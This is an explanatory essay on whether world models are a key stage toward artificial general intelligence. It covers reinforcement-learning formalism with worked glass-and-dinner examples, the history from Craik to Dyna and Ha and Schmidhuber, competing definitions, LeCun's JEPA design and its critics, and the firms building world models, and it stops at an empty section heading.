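# Whether world models are a key stage on the road to artificial general intelligence

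## What "world model", "AGI" and "key stage" mean

A world model is an internal representation of an environment that a system can use to predict what follows from a state and an action. A navigation program has a simple one if it works out where a turn would lead before the car takes it, and people seem to have much richer ones of their kitchens and streets. World models are now central to a debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a machine that can do what people can do across most domains. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in the field, believe world models are essential for AI that is truly smart, scientific and safe. Others hold that the language models behind chatbots already have world models, that machines can do without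 them, or that even a perfect world model would not amount to understanding or general intelligence.

People on different sides of this argument often use the same words for different things. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), the Chinese adaptation of the English feature *Could a new approach to AI finally deliver artificial general intelligence?*, opens with the example of somebody knocking a glass off a table. Asked what happens, a chatbot replies with several hundred words on potential energy and stress waves, while a child of five or six just says that the glass broke.

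The contrast mixes up three abilities. Describing what usually follows an event takes only a record of what tends to happen together, such as a glass falling and then shattering. Predicting the effect of an action is harder, because someone deciding whether to slide the glass nearer the edge has to work out what the slide itself would change. Explaining why the glass broke is harder still, since "because the floor is tiled" implies that the glass would have survived the same fall onto carpet. Both the chatbot's essay and the child's short answer could come from any of these abilities.

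### The formal picture, with a worked example

The standard formal picture comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets it out in general form. At each moment the environment is in some state s, a full description of the environment at that moment. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends on both the previous state and the action. These probabilities make up the transition function. The agent usually cannot see the full state. It gets an observation, such as a camera image, that captures only part of the state, so it has to act on its history of past observations and actions. The agent's policy is the rule that turns that history and a goal into the next action. This setup is called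 a partially observable Markov decision process.

In a toy version, dinner guests keep reaching past a glass for the salt. The glass is either whole or broken, and a guest can reach quickly or slowly.

| State now | Action | Chance it is whole next | Chance it is broken next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Quick reach | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Whole | Slow reach | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Broken | Either | 0 | 1 |

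A quick reach earns 4 points and a slow one earns 2. Breaking the glass loses 10 points and ends the dinner, so nobody earns anything afterwards. With one reach left, the quick reach has an expected value of 4 − 0.20 × 10 = 2.0 points and the slow reach 2 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.9, so quick is slightly better. With two reaches left, it is better to start with the slow one. Quick first gives 2.0 plus an 80% chance of a second reach worth 2.0, for a total of 3.6. Slow first gives 1.9 plus a 99% chance of that second reach, for a total of 3.88. Trying actions in the model first is attractive because an agent with this table can work this out without touching the glass.

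However, the agent needs an accurate table to plan well. If it wrongly believes that a slow reach breaks the glass 5% of the time, slow first is worth 3.4 points and the agent goes back to being quick. An error of four percentage points in one entry has reversed the decision. Longer plans are also harder to make because there are more action sequences to check. Interviewed for Brodsky's IBM article *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of planning a vacation by working out some 800 million muscle activations in advance. He says people avoid this by using many models at many levels of abstraction.

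Under partial observability, an agent has to work out what state it is probably in before it plans, and a world model has to help with that too. Say a guest reaches quickly while looking away and thinks there is a 20% chance that the glass is broken. Then the guest hears a crack. A breaking glass makes that sound 90% of the time, and when the glass is fine, clattering cutlery makes it 10% of the time. The sound therefore raises the guest's estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

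An agent that plans with a learned or given model in this way is model-based. A model-free agent learns directly which actions score well. After enough dinners, it would store something like 3.88 for slow reaches and 3.6 for quick ones, with no record of where the numbers came from. If the penalty for a broken glass then drops from 10 points to 1, the model-based agent recalculates and switches to quick reaches immediately, while the model-free agent needs more dinners before it switches.

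### From Craik to the revival

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and pick the best before acting. He treated the nervous system as a calculating machine that can run in parallel with outside events.

Programmers wrote the world models of early AI programs by hand. *Business World Model* (2026) gives the example of Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, who in 1971 encoded each action with its preconditions and effects, so that a program could plan by searching through the changes those actions would make. This history explains Russell's impatience with the present excitement. He told Brodsky that "AI has been using world models since the 1950s" and that several subfields depend on them entirely. He is right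 that the general idea is old, but systems only later began to learn their models from experience.

Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is the clearest early case. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its model of the world, then takes several imaginary steps in that model and learns from them exactly as it learns from real ones. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* reports a test in a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal. Without imaginary steps, the agent had learned only one move of the route halfway through its second trip. With 100 imaginary steps per real one, it had generally found the best path by the fourth trip.

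In the same paper, Sutton also changed the maze, blocking the short path after 1,000 steps and opening a longer one. Two versions of Dyna found the detour after about 800 more steps, but another version, which also had a learned world model, earned almost no further reward. When he opened a shortcut without closing the old route, only the version with a bonus for retrying neglected actions found it. A learned model can become outdated, and an agent that relies on it has little reason to check whether it is still accurate. These problems were also tiny, and the agent saw the full state.

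Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied the approach to video-game images and popularised the term "world model" in the modern literature. Their agent had three parts. An encoder compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, a recurrent network predicted the next list, and a small controller chose actions. The space of those lists is called a latent space, the internal representation in which a network stores the features of its input that it treats as important. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), describes training the controller by evolution, meaning repeated variation and selection. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent was the first to pass the accepted threshold for solving a car-racing benchmark. On a task from the shooting game Doom, a controller trained entirely inside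 the learned model worked in the real game without further training. The same survey traces the design to a 1990 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber and concludes that the toolkit was the new part.

Interest in world models revived in 2025 and 2026, bringing new funding and many more companies using the term. According to 蒋, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in 2024 to build AI with "spatial intelligence", and LeCun left Meta in December 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised more than $1 billion in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes smaller firms also pursuing world models, including Odyssey, which aims to have AI learn physics, human behaviour and cause and effect directly from video.

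Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute complains in the same Chinese feature that the term "world model" has stretched to cover every shortcoming of present AI. She worries that the industry will use it as a catch-all label for whatever separates today's systems from AGI. If the term just means whatever is missing, the claim that AGI needs a world model is true by definition and tells us nothing new.

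### Competing uses of the term

The biggest split between definitions of "world model" is whether the model represents how things are or predicts how they change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines the first kind. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner's camera turns a living room into an image, which produces activity inside a neural network. The definition requires that a simple function, typically a linear one, can recover the robot's position on a floor plan from that activity. In symbols, φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))), where α is the camera, f₁ the network's early layers, g the simple function, and φ the simplification that turns the room w into a floor plan. The definition also requires that such a function not work equally well on the raw input, because then the map was already in the data and the network didn't produce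 it.

That definition does not cover what happens when the robot moves, which the paper leaves to future work. By the definition at the start, such a map is half of a world model. Conversely, Li and colleagues remark that, under their own definition, Ha and Schmidhuber's systems do not necessarily contain a world model. They also do not infer a model from good performance. A lookup table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, and it seems unhelpful to describe the table as modelling the game.

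A graded scale handles this better than a yes-or-no test. Mitchell explains one by the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. A lookup table sits at the bottom because it can only return stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. To place a system on this scale, we ask which questions we can answer with its model and how much work that takes.

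Companies mostly sort world models by output. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) divides them into renderers, simulators and planners. A renderer produces images for people to look at, such as a drone shot over a city whose buildings would lose their shape if anyone tried to drive between them. A simulator produces states with geometry and physics accurate enough for an architect to measure or a robot to train on. A planner takes an observation and a goal and produces an action.

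This taxonomy is useful for sorting products, but it doesn't match the formal account well. A system that maps observations to actions is a policy, and a policy can be model-free, so a "planner" may contain no identifiable world model. A renderer that only turns a text prompt into a film takes no actions as input. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, objects that the taxonomy classifies outputs without defining the representation behind them, since one internal model could produce all three. It defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built under limited computing power. This definition excludes, for example, a model of a board game.

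Because of this confusion, two papers can both report strong progress on world models without having comparable results. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a vision researcher judges a world model by how good its frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher judges it by whether it improves task performance. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) finds the same divide between Nvidia, which defines world models as generating video, and the researcher Danijar Hafner and colleagues, who predict latent representations of what an action will lead to. The survey *World Models* (2026) proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast the results of actions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic sensory data and may allow no control. The proposal is sensible, but *WorldFoundry* (November 2026) still listed the lack of a shared definition as a basic obstacle.

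Any of these world models can be explicit or implicit. An explicit world model is a separate, trained component that someone can query on its own for predictions, like Ha and Schmidhuber's recurrent network. An implicit world model is information about how an environment works that is present in a system's behaviour or weights rather than in a separate component. Claims about world models in language models nearly always concern the implicit kind.

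### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which match the three abilities in the story of the falling glass. In a hypothetical set of 100 such dinners, each with one quick reach, 20 glasses break. The floor ends up wet at 18 of those 20 dinners and at 2 of the other 80, where somebody spilled a drink.

At the level of association, a wet floor is excellent evidence of a broken glass, because 18 of the 20 dinners with wet floors (90%) had one. At the level of intervention, if someone pours water on the floor, glasses still break 20% of the time, because water on the floor does not break glasses. A system that had learned only which things occur together could get the first number right and the second badly wrong. A causal model gives the second number too, because it predicts what would happen if somebody changed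 something from outside.

The counterfactual level concerns one particular event, such as whether a glass that broke after a quick reach at dinner would have survived a slow one. Quick reaches break 20 glasses in 100 and slow reaches break 1, so at most 1 of those 20 would have broken anyway, and the probability that a slow reach would have saved this glass is between 95% and 100%. The range is narrow only because the two rates are so different. If left-handed and right-handed reaches each broke the glass half the time, the probability that the other hand would have saved it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because it depends on whether the same glasses are fragile under both hands, which can't be determined from these probabilities. So even a perfect transition function can fall short of explaining why a particular glass broke.

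Observation can also mislead at the intervention level. If guests reach slowly only when the glass is already near the edge, someone who just watches them could conclude that slow reaches are dangerous. Zhu distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observation, from action-conditioned models, which predict how an environment responds to the agent's actions. Feeding recorded actions into a model does not by itself prevent this mistake if the people in the recordings had reasons for acting as they did.

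In *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, Mitchell (2023) requires all three levels in her description of human mental models. These models reflect causes as well as correlations, predict the results of possible actions, and let a driver imagine what would have happened without braking in time. This is much more than a transition function, and the difference explains some of the misunderstanding between researchers. An engineer who has built a good next-frame predictor and a cognitive scientist who says it has no world model may both be correct.

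### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ at least as much. Some definitions are based on performance. The *Levels of AGI* framework, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, grades a system on how well it does tasks and how wide a range it can do, regardless of how it gets its results. A pocket calculator scores high on the first measure and very low on the second.

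A second family of definitions compares machine and human cognitive abilities one by one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results, and combine the scores into a total from 0 to 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate had until then mostly ignored the literature on human intelligence. A system with superb general knowledge but almost no long-term memory fails the standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems of 2024 and 2025 had about that profile.

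A third group emphasizes learning. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs puzzle benchmarks, aims to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and warns that a perfect score on its latest test would not prove AGI. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness similarly says that a truly intelligent system should be more compact than a person, have read far less, and still learn and reason better.

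The choice of definition affects when AGI is said to have arrived. In September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could take on an open-ended set of tasks.

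The case for world models also depends on how AGI is defined. If only performance counts, a system made up of a vast number of narrow tricks might qualify as AGI, and whether one could be built without a world model is an open empirical question. If learning counts, the test itself nearly requires a world model. AGI Society describes ARC-AGI-3, the latest ARC test, as placing agents in unfamiliar environments where they must explore, infer the goal and build a model of how the environment works.

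### Four readings of "key stage"

The claim that world models are a key stage on the road to AGI can mean any of four things, and evidence for one often does not support another.

- World models are necessary: no system can be an AGI without one. A general system that demonstrably lacked a world model would refute this. The claim gets easier to defend, and less interesting, the more loosely its defenders define an implicit world model.
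- World models are sufficient: a good enough one would bring AGI with it, or nearly. Hafner leans this way in 蒋, saying that a system able to represent the rules by which the world runs would be extremely close to AGI. LeCun, in the same piece, calls the world model a crucial part of an intelligent system and not the whole of it.
- A world model is a separate component that engineers must build first. LeCun's proposed architecture, which has a module for the purpose, embodies this reading. It would be false if training on text or on tasks produced an adequate implicit model as a by-product, even if every AGI turned out to need a world model.
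- World models are the quickest route: other roads exist, but this one takes less data, computing power or time. That is a claim about costs. Only comparisons between rival systems can settle it, and the answer may change from year to year.

Theorems that tie an agent's competence to what it must have encoded about its environment bear on whether world models are necessary, but not on whether anyone should build one as a separate module. Likewise, a robot that learns faster with an explicit model is evidence about the quickest route, but doesn't show whether a slower robot could get there without one. The common verdict that world models are perhaps necessary but certainly not sufficient, which is roughly 蒋's conclusion, doesn't address whether to build a separate module or whether world models are the quickest route. Those are the two readings of "key stage" that matter most to a laboratory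 deciding what to build next.

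## The view that machines need a world model that language models lack

LeCun holds the strongest version of this view. He thinks that no machine will reach human-level intelligence without a world model, that language models lack one, and that engineers should build it as a separate, trained part of the system. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) lays out a design for such a system. It is a position paper without experiments, and LeCun admits that almost all of its ideas are older.

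The argument has four premises. Acting well requires predicting consequences. Text leaves out much of the physical world, so a system that learns only from text won't learn to make those predictions. Video contains much of what is missing, but a model that tries to predict every pixel wastes capacity on unpredictable details. Finally, planning should be a search over predicted outcomes, and a language model that just writes one word after another doesn't do that search.

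### Where LeCun, Li and Hassabis differ

In January 2026 LeCun and Hassabis both told audiences at Davos that today's language models would not reach human-level intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that they otherwise disagreed widely. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and leads development of its Gemini models, thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be enough. He put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, though not from models built exactly like the present ones. He said the missing abilities include learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Engineers could in principle add all of these to a language model, so his view allows for language models to be part of an AGI system.

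LeCun wants a completely different approach. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he regards language models as essentially a dead end, and he dismissed the industry's bet that they will reach human level as "complete BS". (He also rejects the term AGI, because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised.)

In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, Fei-Fei Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark", fluent but without experience of the things they describe. She argues that they lack spatial intelligence, the ability people use to park a car by imagining the gap between bumper and kerb, though she does not claim they are a dead end. She wants world models that accept many kinds of input, predict the next state after an action, and generate whole environments with consistent geometry and physics. LeCun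 agrees that language models have this limitation but rejects generation as the way to train a world model.

LeCun and Google DeepMind also want world models for different jobs. In LeCun's design, the agent has a world model that it consults before acting. Google DeepMind's work on Genie, its line of interactive video models, treats the world model largely as a training ground. The NeurIPS keynote abstract *Genie 3* describes world models as "a key stepping stone along the path to AGI" because agents could practise in an unlimited supply of simulated environments. Once trained, an agent could act on what it had learned without using the simulator. The Genie programme is therefore mostly a bet that world models are the quickest route to AGI, whereas LeCun claims that an intelligent machine must contain one.

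### Acting and predicting

LeCun said in a talk at Brown that everybody in AI now talks about agents, but that almost no agents can predict what their actions will do. His 2022 paper gives the example of taking a bend too fast. A self-driving system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of trials before it slows down for bends. A person knows enough everyday physics to foresee that the car will skid, and LeCun thinks this is why an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

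Those 20 hours come after about 17 years of watching things move and fall. That supports LeCun's point about background knowledge, but it also means the 20-hour figure understates the total experience a person needs.

The premise that competent action requires prediction is too strong as a general claim. LeCun's own design includes a reactive mode, "Mode-1", in which a policy maps the perceived state directly to an action without using the world model. An experienced driver on an empty road probably acts in much the same way. The premise is much more convincing for situations that are new to the agent, and for those in which a single mistake would do too much harm for the agent to learn by trial and error.

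### What text leaves out

LeCun argues that much of common sense does not appear in any text, because people pick it up before they can talk. Infants learn that hidden objects still exist before they learn that unsupported objects fall. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes eight-month-olds who systematically throw their toys off a highchair and watch them drop. A helium balloon fascinates them because it breaks the rule they have just learned.

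Li adds that multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text, rarely did better than chance in late 2025 at estimating distance, orientation and size. Her historical examples are less persuasive. She credits spatial intelligence with Eratosthenes' measurement of the Earth, and says that text alone cannot capture such feats. But once somebody had noticed that shadows differed between Alexandria and Syene, words and numbers were enough to work out the rest. The Sun stood 7 degrees from overhead in Alexandria when it was directly overhead in Syene, and 7 degrees is about 1/51 of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is about 51 times the distance between the two cities.

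In his talks, LeCun has put figures on how thin text is. A large language model trains on roughly 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. At 3 bytes each that makes 9 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person about 500,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres running to the brain, and LeCun allows one byte per fibre per second:

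57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

On these figures, the child has seen slightly more data in four years than the model gets from nearly all public text. An earlier version of the argument assumed ten bytes per fibre and a smaller body of text, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a rough guess about how much data each nerve fibre carries.

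A deeper problem is that counting bytes doesn't measure how much someone learns from them. A baby who stares at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes by this method, as many as several thousand books contain, and presumably learns very little. LeCun answers that redundancy is useful, since a system can only learn by prediction if some parts of its data give clues about other parts. That is true, but it doesn't make a byte from looking at the ceiling as informative as a byte of text. Blind children also weaken the argument, because they lack this entire stream of data and still acquire common sense. They do have touch and hearing, so their case is stronger evidence against the optic-nerve calculation than against the general idea that people learn from more than words.

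Even if the arithmetic is right, it shows only that video contains a lot of information. It gives no reason to prefer LeCun's design to a language model that also trains on images and video. LeCun replies that people have already cut video frames into little squares, turned the squares into tokens and trained a huge model to predict the next tokens, and in his judgement it doesn't work that well. The third premise is his explanation of why.

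### Predicting in latent space

A language model can express its uncertainty about the next token by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 numbers. There are far too many possible video frames to do the same. Even an 8-by-8 image of black or white pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible versions, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Predicting a single frame doesn't help much either. If a car at a fork is equally likely to go left or right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error shows a half-transparent car on both roads. LeCun notes that early video predictors produced blurry images.

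Current video generators avoid this problem by sampling one plausible future at a time, without listing the alternatives, so the number of possible frames doesn't prevent them from producing a convincing one. LeCun's complaint about waste is stronger, because a generator has to use capacity on details such as the texture of a carpet, leaves in the wind and ripples on a pond, none of which it can get right for long. He points out that science progresses by leaving out such details. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature without including the position and speed of every molecule.

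His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It works as follows.

1. An encoder turns what the system sees now, say a clip of a car approaching a fork, into a short list of numbers, sₓ. Ideally these capture the car's position, heading and speed, and omit the trees along the road.
2. A second encoder does the same for what happened next, giving s_y.
3. A predictor takes sₓ and tries to guess s_y. It can also take an action as input, along with a latent variable z that stands for whatever the present leaves open. Here z would be 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right.
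4. The distance between the guess and s_y is the prediction error, which LeCun calls the energy. Training adjusts the encoders and the predictor to make this error small on real sequences.

The system predicts in latent space instead of drawing the next frame, so leaving out the trees does not increase its error. To predict several possible futures, it runs the predictor again with different values of z.

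The system can satisfy this training signal without learning anything. If both encoders output the same list for every input, every prediction is perfect. LeCun calls this collapse. A plain pixel predictor can't collapse in this way, because its target, the next frame, is fixed.

One way to prevent collapse is to also train the system to give high energy to mismatched pairs, such as the car at the fork followed by a clip of a kitchen. LeCun argues against these contrastive methods because the number of mismatched examples needed may, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the length of the representation. He prefers to add penalties that force the representation to carry information. His main example, VICReg, uses two such penalties.

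Suppose that there are four clips and that the representation is only two numbers long. Complete collapse gives all four clips (0, 0). The variance penalty stops this by requiring each number to vary from clip to clip by at least a set amount. The encoder could still satisfy it cheaply, by giving (1, 1) to two clips and (−1, −1) to the other two, so that the second number just repeats the first. The covariance penalty discourages such copying by pushing the correlation between the numbers towards zero. The codes (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) would meet both requirements and tell all four clips apart. Since the encoders also have to keep the prediction error low, they have a reason to use the two numbers for features that help to forecast what comes next. (The actual method first expands the representation into a longer list and applies the penalties to that.)

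The latent variable z opens another loophole. If z can hold as much information as s_y, the predictor can ignore the present and copy s_y from z. LeCun proposes limiting how much information z can hold, for instance by allowing it only a few values. With two values, the predictor can predict at most two futures for each present.

A harder problem is that predictable features aren't always useful. For a driver, what a child at the kerb will do matters more than anything else in view, yet it is much harder to predict than the pattern on a wall, which is irrelevant. LeCun recognises that his training criteria leave the choice of which features to keep to the architecture of the encoders and the predictor. He suggests also training the system to predict quantities its designers know are important for a class of tasks. This seems sensible, but it brings back some of the hand-picking that the encoder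 was meant to replace.

### Planning as a search over outcomes

The world model is one of six modules in the 2022 design. A perception module estimates the current state, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, an actor proposes actions, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task. The cost module scores how bad each state is. Part of this score comes from the intrinsic cost, which covers things like damage, low battery or a person in pain. LeCun wants the designers to fix it permanently so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour by changing which states count as unpleasant. The rest comes from a critic, a trainable part that estimates future costs. LeCun (2023) calls systems of this kind "objective-driven".

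In planning mode, or "Mode-2", the actor proposes a sequence of actions and the world model predicts the resulting states. The cost module adds up their costs, and the actor changes the sequence to lower the total. After several rounds, the agent carries out the first action, looks at the result and plans again. Control engineers have used this loop since the 1950s or so under the name model-predictive control, but LeCun's agent learns the model and part of the cost.

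Suppose a robot has to slide a full glass 10 cm to a coaster and looks two pushes ahead. Its world model predicts that a push of a given length moves the glass that far and makes the water slop by the same amount. The cost of each predicted state is the square of the distance left plus the square of the slop. For pushes a₀ and a₁, the total is

F = (10 − a₀)² + a₀² + (10 − a₀ − a₁)² + a₁²

The robot starts with a plan to do nothing, which has a cost of 200. It then works out how fast the cost would change if each push got a little longer. The rate is −40 for the first push and −20 for the second, so both should get longer, the first by more. The robot sets the pushes to 4 cm and 2 cm, a tenth of the size of each rate, and repeats the calculation from there.

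| Plan | First push (cm) | Second push (cm) | Distance left after each (cm) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 0 | 0 | 10, then 10 | 200 |
| One adjustment | 4 | 2 | 6, then 4 | 72 |
| Two adjustments | 5.2 | 2.4 | 4.8, then 2.4 | 61.6 |
| Best plan | 6 | 2 | 4, then 2 | 60 |

The robot makes only the first push, of 6 cm. If the table is sticky and the glass moves just 5 cm, the robot sees that 5 cm remain and makes a new plan, with pushes of 3 cm and 1 cm. Without replanning, its next push would have been the planned 2 cm. Frequent replanning can let an agent work with a world model that is slightly wrong.

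The example is easy because the cost changes smoothly. Near the edge of the table, moving one more millimetre can break a glass, and the gradient of the cost doesn't show this in advance. LeCun accepts that gradients may fail in such cases and that the agent would then need other search methods. Planning is also slow, so he proposes training the reactive policy to imitate the results of planning, much as a learner driver's deliberate steps become habit.

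Long tasks need the several levels of abstraction that Russell described, so LeCun stacks one JEPA on another, with the upper one predicting further ahead in less detail. For a commute, the upper level might choose to drive to the station and catch a train, and the lower levels would work out how to get through the front door. The configurator has to break the task into subgoals, but LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of his proposal and leaves open how it could learn to do this. That is a large gap, since choosing good subgoals is arguably most of what makes planning hard.

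LeCun complains that language models do no search of this kind, though in the conversation with Manyika he limits this to a "pure" language model. He grants that some current systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he considers a very primitive form of search. He thinks the search should take place in an abstract, continuous space rather than among words. That is plausible for sliding a glass but less obvious for writing a proof or a program, where the steps are discrete and a computer can check the result. LeCun himself credits Google's AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which searched over discrete moves in board games.

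### Whether errors compound with every token

LeCun has another argument against language models that he has often used in lectures. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that there is no way back. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token a language model produces has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer is correct about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concludes that long answers are bound to go wrong and that only a major redesign can fix this.

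The mathematics is right, but the assumptions don't fit what these systems do. Kahn reports that LeCun himself acknowledged at Davos that language models can write code. Under those assumptions, an error rate of 0.1% per token would mean that a 10,000-token program worked about once in 22,000 attempts. To work half the time, it would need an error rate below 1 in 14,000.

One reason for the mismatch is that most tokens don't involve a choice that matters. A closing bracket must eventually follow an opening one, and many different variable names would work equally well. If those 10,000 tokens contain 50 choices that matter, and the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, the program still works 61% of the time.

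Models can also correct their mistakes. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance per token of going off track, and a 10% chance per token of recovering once it has. Its chance of being on track levels off at 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%, however long the text gets. Making several attempts and checking them also helps. If each attempt at an answer succeeds 37% of the time, ten independent attempts include at least one success 99% of the time. This is only useful if there is a way to identify a correct answer, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for medical advice.

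The formula does apply to tasks in which errors go unnoticed or can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a glass. However, LeCun's planner has the same weakness. It feeds each predicted state back into the world model to get the next one, so if each step has a 1% chance of going astray, a 100-step prediction stays correct only 37% of the time. His solution is to act, observe the result and plan again. A language-model agent does something very similar when it runs its program and reads the error message. The argument supports checking against the world often, but gives little reason to prefer one architecture to the other.

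### The case for generating observations after all

Some researchers agree with LeCun that machines need a world model but think he has designed it badly. Eric Xing and colleagues argued this in *Critiques of World Models* (2025). *PAN* (2025), which presents a world model that generates video, builds on their work and restates its main objections.

The first objection is that a system that makes predictions only in latent space can always predict perfectly by representing everything as the same constant, a failure called collapse. Xing and colleagues regard the penalties that prevent this as brittle rules of thumb. Requiring the system to reconstruct the actual observation also prevents collapse, because a constant doesn't contain enough information to redraw a scene.

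Their second objection is a theorem. A model that reconstructs the next observation well must also predict well in latent space, because a well-behaved encoder gives nearly identical images nearly identical representations. But a model can predict well in latent space and still reconstruct badly, because its encoder might have discarded information about the glass that the robot is meant to be sliding.

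The theorem weakens LeCun's argument less than it seems to. If a crack in the glass covers 40 of a frame's 40,000 pixels, a generator that misses the crack still gets 99.9% of the pixels right, but any useful encoder would represent cracked glass very differently from sound glass. Good reconstruction therefore guarantees good latent prediction only when the pixel error is small compared with the smallest detail that matters. Unpredictable details in carpets and leaves can keep the error from getting that low. *PAN* also reports that its training ran smoothly, which is evidence of stability but doesn't show whether the model is wasting capacity.

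Later work supporting LeCun's approach answers some of these objections. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a JEPA that trains stably from raw pixels, with all its parts learning together, so collapse looks more like an engineering problem than a fatal flaw. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link a JEPA's training error to its planning regret, meaning how far its plans fall short of the best possible ones. They also find that a longer latent representation can capture more of the environment but takes more data to learn reliably. In their experiments, predicting in latent space held up better than predicting raw inputs when the observations had unpredictable parts and when the planning tasks were difficult.

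LeCun argues that his design should perform better under those conditions, so the result counts in his favour. It doesn't show that latent prediction is better everywhere, and experiments that accompany a theory paper are a modest test. The two sides also disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. *PAN* keeps an abstract internal state too, and the remaining disagreement is mainly about whether the system should have to convert that state back into a form it can compare with the real observation.

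### What the three groups are building

Google DeepMind takes the generative approach. Its Genie 3 produces an explorable environment at 24 frames per second and keeps it consistent for a few minutes, according to NeurIPS. It has no game engine, according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, so if a user bumps into a ball, the network itself has to predict that the ball will roll. In January 2026, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced that US subscribers to Google's top AI plan could use Genie 3 to create and explore their own worlds. For the company's AGI plans, though, the important users are the AI agents that could train in these worlds.

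World Labs has been moving from tools for designers towards robots. It considers simulators the most important of the three kinds of world model in its taxonomy. World Labs' *Research & Insights* lists its releases. Marble, which generates 3D environments from text, images or video, became generally available in November 2025. In July 2026 the company bought the robotics firm SceniX and described a way to copy real places into simulation for training robots. It released Atlas, a successor to Marble, on November 12, 2026, a week after showing a version that runs in real time. By then the chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy the company, for $8.2 billion according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*. World Labs (2026) expects the deal to close by the end of the year and says its cofounder Li will become AMD's chief scientist.

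AMI Labs is the company following LeCun's blueprint. Its *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) describes its goal as building world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore the unpredictable details. Investors valued the Paris company at $3.5 billion in March, when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its first official partner is Nabla, which makes software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. The encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says the company doesn't expect to have a product to sell for about five years. LeCun is also cautious about the science, and told the audience at Brown University that in five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

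## The view that language models already build one

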